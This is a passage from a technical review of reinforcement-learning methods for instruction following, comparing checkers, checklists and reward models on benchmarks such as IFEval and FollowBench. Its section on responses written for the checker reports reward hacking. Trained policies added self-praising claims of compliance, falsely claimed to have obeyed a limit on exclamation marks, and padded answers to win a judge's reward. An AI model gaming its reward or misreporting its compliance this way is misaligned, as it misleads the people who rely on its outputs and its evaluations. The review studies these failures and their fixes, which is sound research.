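The table also shows that Ren and colleagues' checker produced most of the gains with little compute. It scored a four-constraint response in 0.2 seconds instead of 25. They say it trains a better policy than QwQ does, but that holds only against QwQ's all-or-nothing verdicts, and not on CFBench. The Bradley-Terry model, which learns from comparisons of whole responses, did much worse and left the FollowBench score slightly below where it started.

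### Checklists against ordinary reward models

The checklist experiment makes the same comparison with established reward models. All the policies in the table started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were trained on responses to the same pool of prompts, but a different scorer chose the preferred responses for each. The table reports the loose task-level rate for IFEval, the task-level rate for FollowBench, a constraint-level rate for InFoBench, and a length-controlled win rate in ordinary chat for AlpacaEval.

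| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 |

The fourth row is the most useful control, because the same large model gave each response 25 scores but had no checklist. The policy got worse on all four tests, so the benefit doesn't come just from using a larger model as the judge. Removing the programs lowered the FollowBench score from 75.3% to 73.8%, so they contributed part of the gain.

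The title overstates the result somewhat. Skywork was clearly better for ordinary chat, and the checklist changed almost nothing on IFEval's strict task-level rate (72.5% before and 72.6% after). Checklists helped most when several constraints applied together. With five constraints on FollowBench, the task-level rate rose from 54.4% to 61.8%. For a model without instruction training, checklists helped less than ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Checklist training raised that model's FollowBench average from 38.8% to 51.7%, while fine-tuning on WildChat raised it to 55.8%.

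Skywork and ArmoRM were nevertheless more accurate than the checklists on RewardBench. This agrees with Malik and colleagues' finding that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily train a better policy. The gap in accuracy was largest for safety, where the checklists got 71.4% of comparisons right and Skywork got 93.0%, so checklists can't replace safety training.

Scoring all the responses took about four days on eight H100 GPUs. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half with little loss on IFEval and InFoBench, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

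### System prompts, later turns and unseen constraints

The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval scores are loose task-level rates, except RIFL's, which is the average of the loose and strict results. The tests for later turns are AdvancedIF for RIFL, the third turn of Multi-IF (a multilingual extension of IFEval) for *VerIF*, and MultiChallenge for Ren and colleagues' method. The system-prompt tests are AdvancedIF and SysBench.

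| Method and starting model | IFEval | Later turns | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIFL, Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9 → 90.0 | 51.0 → 56.4 | 42.4 → 51.5 |
| VerIF, Tülu 3 after fine-tuning only | 71.7 → 87.1 | 40.3 → 54.0 | 33.2 → 54.7 |
| VerIF, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.1 → 79.5 | 32.7 → 41.9 | 16.9 → 26.5 |
| Self-supervised checker, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 → 83.0 | 16.2 → 19.1 | – |
| Self-supervised checker, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 → 87.1 | 21.4 → 28.7 | – |
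| Checklists, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 → 77.3 | – | – |

The *VerIF* result on system prompts is the most encouraging, because the training data contained only single English messages. It also fits the earlier analysis of SysBench, in which most failures occurred without any conflict between the user and the system prompt. A model that gets better at satisfying several constraints should fail less often when there is no conflict. It won't necessarily get better at refusing a user who asks for something the system prompt forbids, and Peng and colleagues' main results don't separate the two cases.

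*VerIF*'s model scores 21 points higher on SysBench than its starting model, an early version of Tülu 3 that had been through fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Tülu 3's developers trained the same starting model further, with about 271,000 preference pairs and rewards from programs, and reached 48.9%. *VerIF*'s model scores 6 points higher than that version.

RIFL's training started from a finished model, so its nine-point gain on system prompts may be the better guide to what a developer could expect. But the same company wrote both the training prompts and AdvancedIF's prompts. On MultiChallenge, which came from a different source, He and colleagues report a rise from 37.4% to 40.3%. That benchmark has only 273 conversations, so the rise amounts to about eight conversations and could easily be noise.

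Ren and colleagues tested eight models, which makes small gains more convincing. All eight improved on MultiChallenge, by 0.4 to 9.6 points, and seven improved on AgentIF. AgentIF's instructions come from real agent applications and average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. These instructions are probably closer to a long commercial system prompt than anything in the training data.

There is less evidence on constraints absent from training. Ren and colleagues' training data included JSON output and limits on words in capitals, which IFEval also tests, and their gains were mostly larger on IFEval (2.6 to 21.6 points) than on ComplexBench (0.9 to 5.5). Peng and colleagues report improvement on IFEval constraint types that they did not train on. But none of these papers' main results include IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues designed to test whether models can follow constraints they have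 not practised. A 15-point gain on IFEval could therefore still come partly from practice on the constraints it tests.

### Other abilities and the choice of grader

The training in *VerIF* did little damage to the models' other skills. The Tülu model rose from 78.8% to 83.4% on school mathematics problems and stayed within about a point of its earlier scores on harder mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The distilled Qwen model lost about a point on both AlpacaEval and hard mathematics and gained on the other tests. Ren and colleagues mixed mathematics and science problems into their training data to preserve other skills, but still report declines on some general benchmarks. One of their models lost half a point out of ten on a writing test. He and colleagues tested RIFL only on instruction following, so whether it harms other abilities is unknown.

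If the same judge were used for training and grading, a policy could score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The main results mostly avoid this. Programs grade IFEval and Multi-IF, and the benchmarks that need a judge use a different one from training. For AdvancedIF, the fine-tuned Maverick checker supplied the rewards and o3-mini did the grading, but both received the same grading instructions and may make some of the same mistakes. The programs used in training also check many of the same kinds of rule as IFEval.

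### Responses written for the checker

In RIFL's first runs, the policy exploited a weakness in the checker. It began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the checker gave these responses higher rewards than they deserved. He and colleagues responded by using the better-trained checker and adding two criteria to every prompt. The response must contain no odd additions, such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end.

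In one example, a teacher wants number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the extra criteria, the trained model followed most jokes with a note on which requirements they met, then revised a joke and repeated the whole set several times. With the criteria, it wrote five plain jokes. Another prompt asks for a dragon-themed birthday invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original Maverick as its judge used more than five, claimed to have reduced them, and rewrote the invitation repeatedly. The policy trained with the fine-tuned checker wrote a clean invitation, which He and colleagues present as the good result, but it contains ten exclamation marks. The better checker stopped the self-praise in this case but didn't make the model follow the rule. A program that counts exclamation marks would have caught the mistake.

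He and colleagues say that the extra criteria fully solved the problem, though they give only examples as evidence. The criteria also address tricks that the researchers had already noticed. The checklist experiment needed a similar fix after models started writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Its researchers added a maximum-weight criterion to every checklist, requiring a direct answer without off-topic material. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery of the user and needless length as typical tricks. It also provides a test environment in which researchers give the judge a known bias and watch how the policy learns to exploit it, and an automated method for detecting such exploitation in training data.

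A more accurate checker can't fix a list that omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates checking errors from omissions in the list by comparing the training judge with a panel of three strong judges from different model families. Stronger training judges still gave some undeserved credit, but less of it. Even with strong judging, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

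*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while the judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a particular medical fact. The trained model wrote longer answers that made many claims, and it met 42.5% of those criteria, up from 27.6% before training. It did worse on criteria about what a response should leave out.

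This particular trick would be harder to use against the library's rules, because two of them limit what a reply may contain. But "Please ask at the help desk. Can I help with anything else?" follows all four rules and gets the full reward under either the mean or all-or-nothing, although it never explains how to renew a card. A policy trained only on those rules could learn to give that reply to every visitor. The rubric needs a fifth criterion that checks whether the reply answers the question, and the developer should probably make the whole reward depend on it.

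*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a general defence, which is to remove a random part of the rubric at each training step and score every response to a prompt on the rest, so that a policy can't rely on one template that satisfies a fixed list. This may help against padding. However, if the criteria have equal weights and the number removed is fixed, a response's average reward over many steps is the same as with the full rubric, so any benefit must come from the variation between steps. Dropout also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote, and the library's B and C would tie in the steps that omit the closing question.

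### Training a model to write helpful context

In *ContextIF*, Zhong and colleagues use a reward to train a second model, a generator, that writes extra text for the prompt. Despite its name, this is not a method for context-aware reward models. The generator's text contains a summary of the constraints, a new question with similar constraints and an answer that follows them. For the library, the generator might summarise the four rules and add a 70-word example that is about returning a book and ends in a question. The answering model then receives this text along with the visitor's request, and its weights don't change.

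The generator gets one point if its output has the required format. Llama 3 70B awards up to three more for an accurate summary, a suitable question and an answer that obeys the constraints. It is never given the final reply to the user, so this reward scores the context itself, unlike a context-aware reward model, which scores a response in its context.

The table shows the average of IFEval's four rates for Llama 3 8B as the answering model.

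| Setup | IFEval average |
|---|---|
| No added context | 77.1 |
| Context from the untrained generator | 81.0 |
| Context from GPT-4o | 82.8 |
| Context from the trained generator | 83.4 |
| No added context, answering model trained directly | 80.7 |

Adding a summary and an example, even without training the generator, accounts for about 3.9 of the 6.2 points, and training the generator adds the other 2.4. The last row is a control in which Zhong and colleagues trained the answering model itself with GRPO, using the same 4,000 prompts and judge. The comparison slightly favours *ContextIF*, because its answering model gets a longer prompt and the generator has to write extra text for every request.

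Zhong and colleagues also trained the generator on two incomplete rewards, and both times it did worse than the untrained generator, which averaged 81.0%. The average was 78.5% when the reward left out the point for an answer that obeys the constraints, and 79.2% when it left out the point for the summary.

On the third turn of Multi-IF, the score rose from 43.9% to 53.5%. When Zhong and colleagues withheld length and keyword constraints from training, *ContextIF* still beat a fine-tuned rival by 8 points on each. These constraints were new to the generator, but the frozen answering model may already have been trained on them. The results include no test of system prompts.

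Because the answering model stays frozen, a developer can switch the generator off and get the original model back. With the generator on, scores for general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points. Direct training lowered the same scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points, too little to count as real harm. Programs graded IFEval, and replacing the Llama judge with Qwen2.5-72B during training gave practically the same average, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular judge model.
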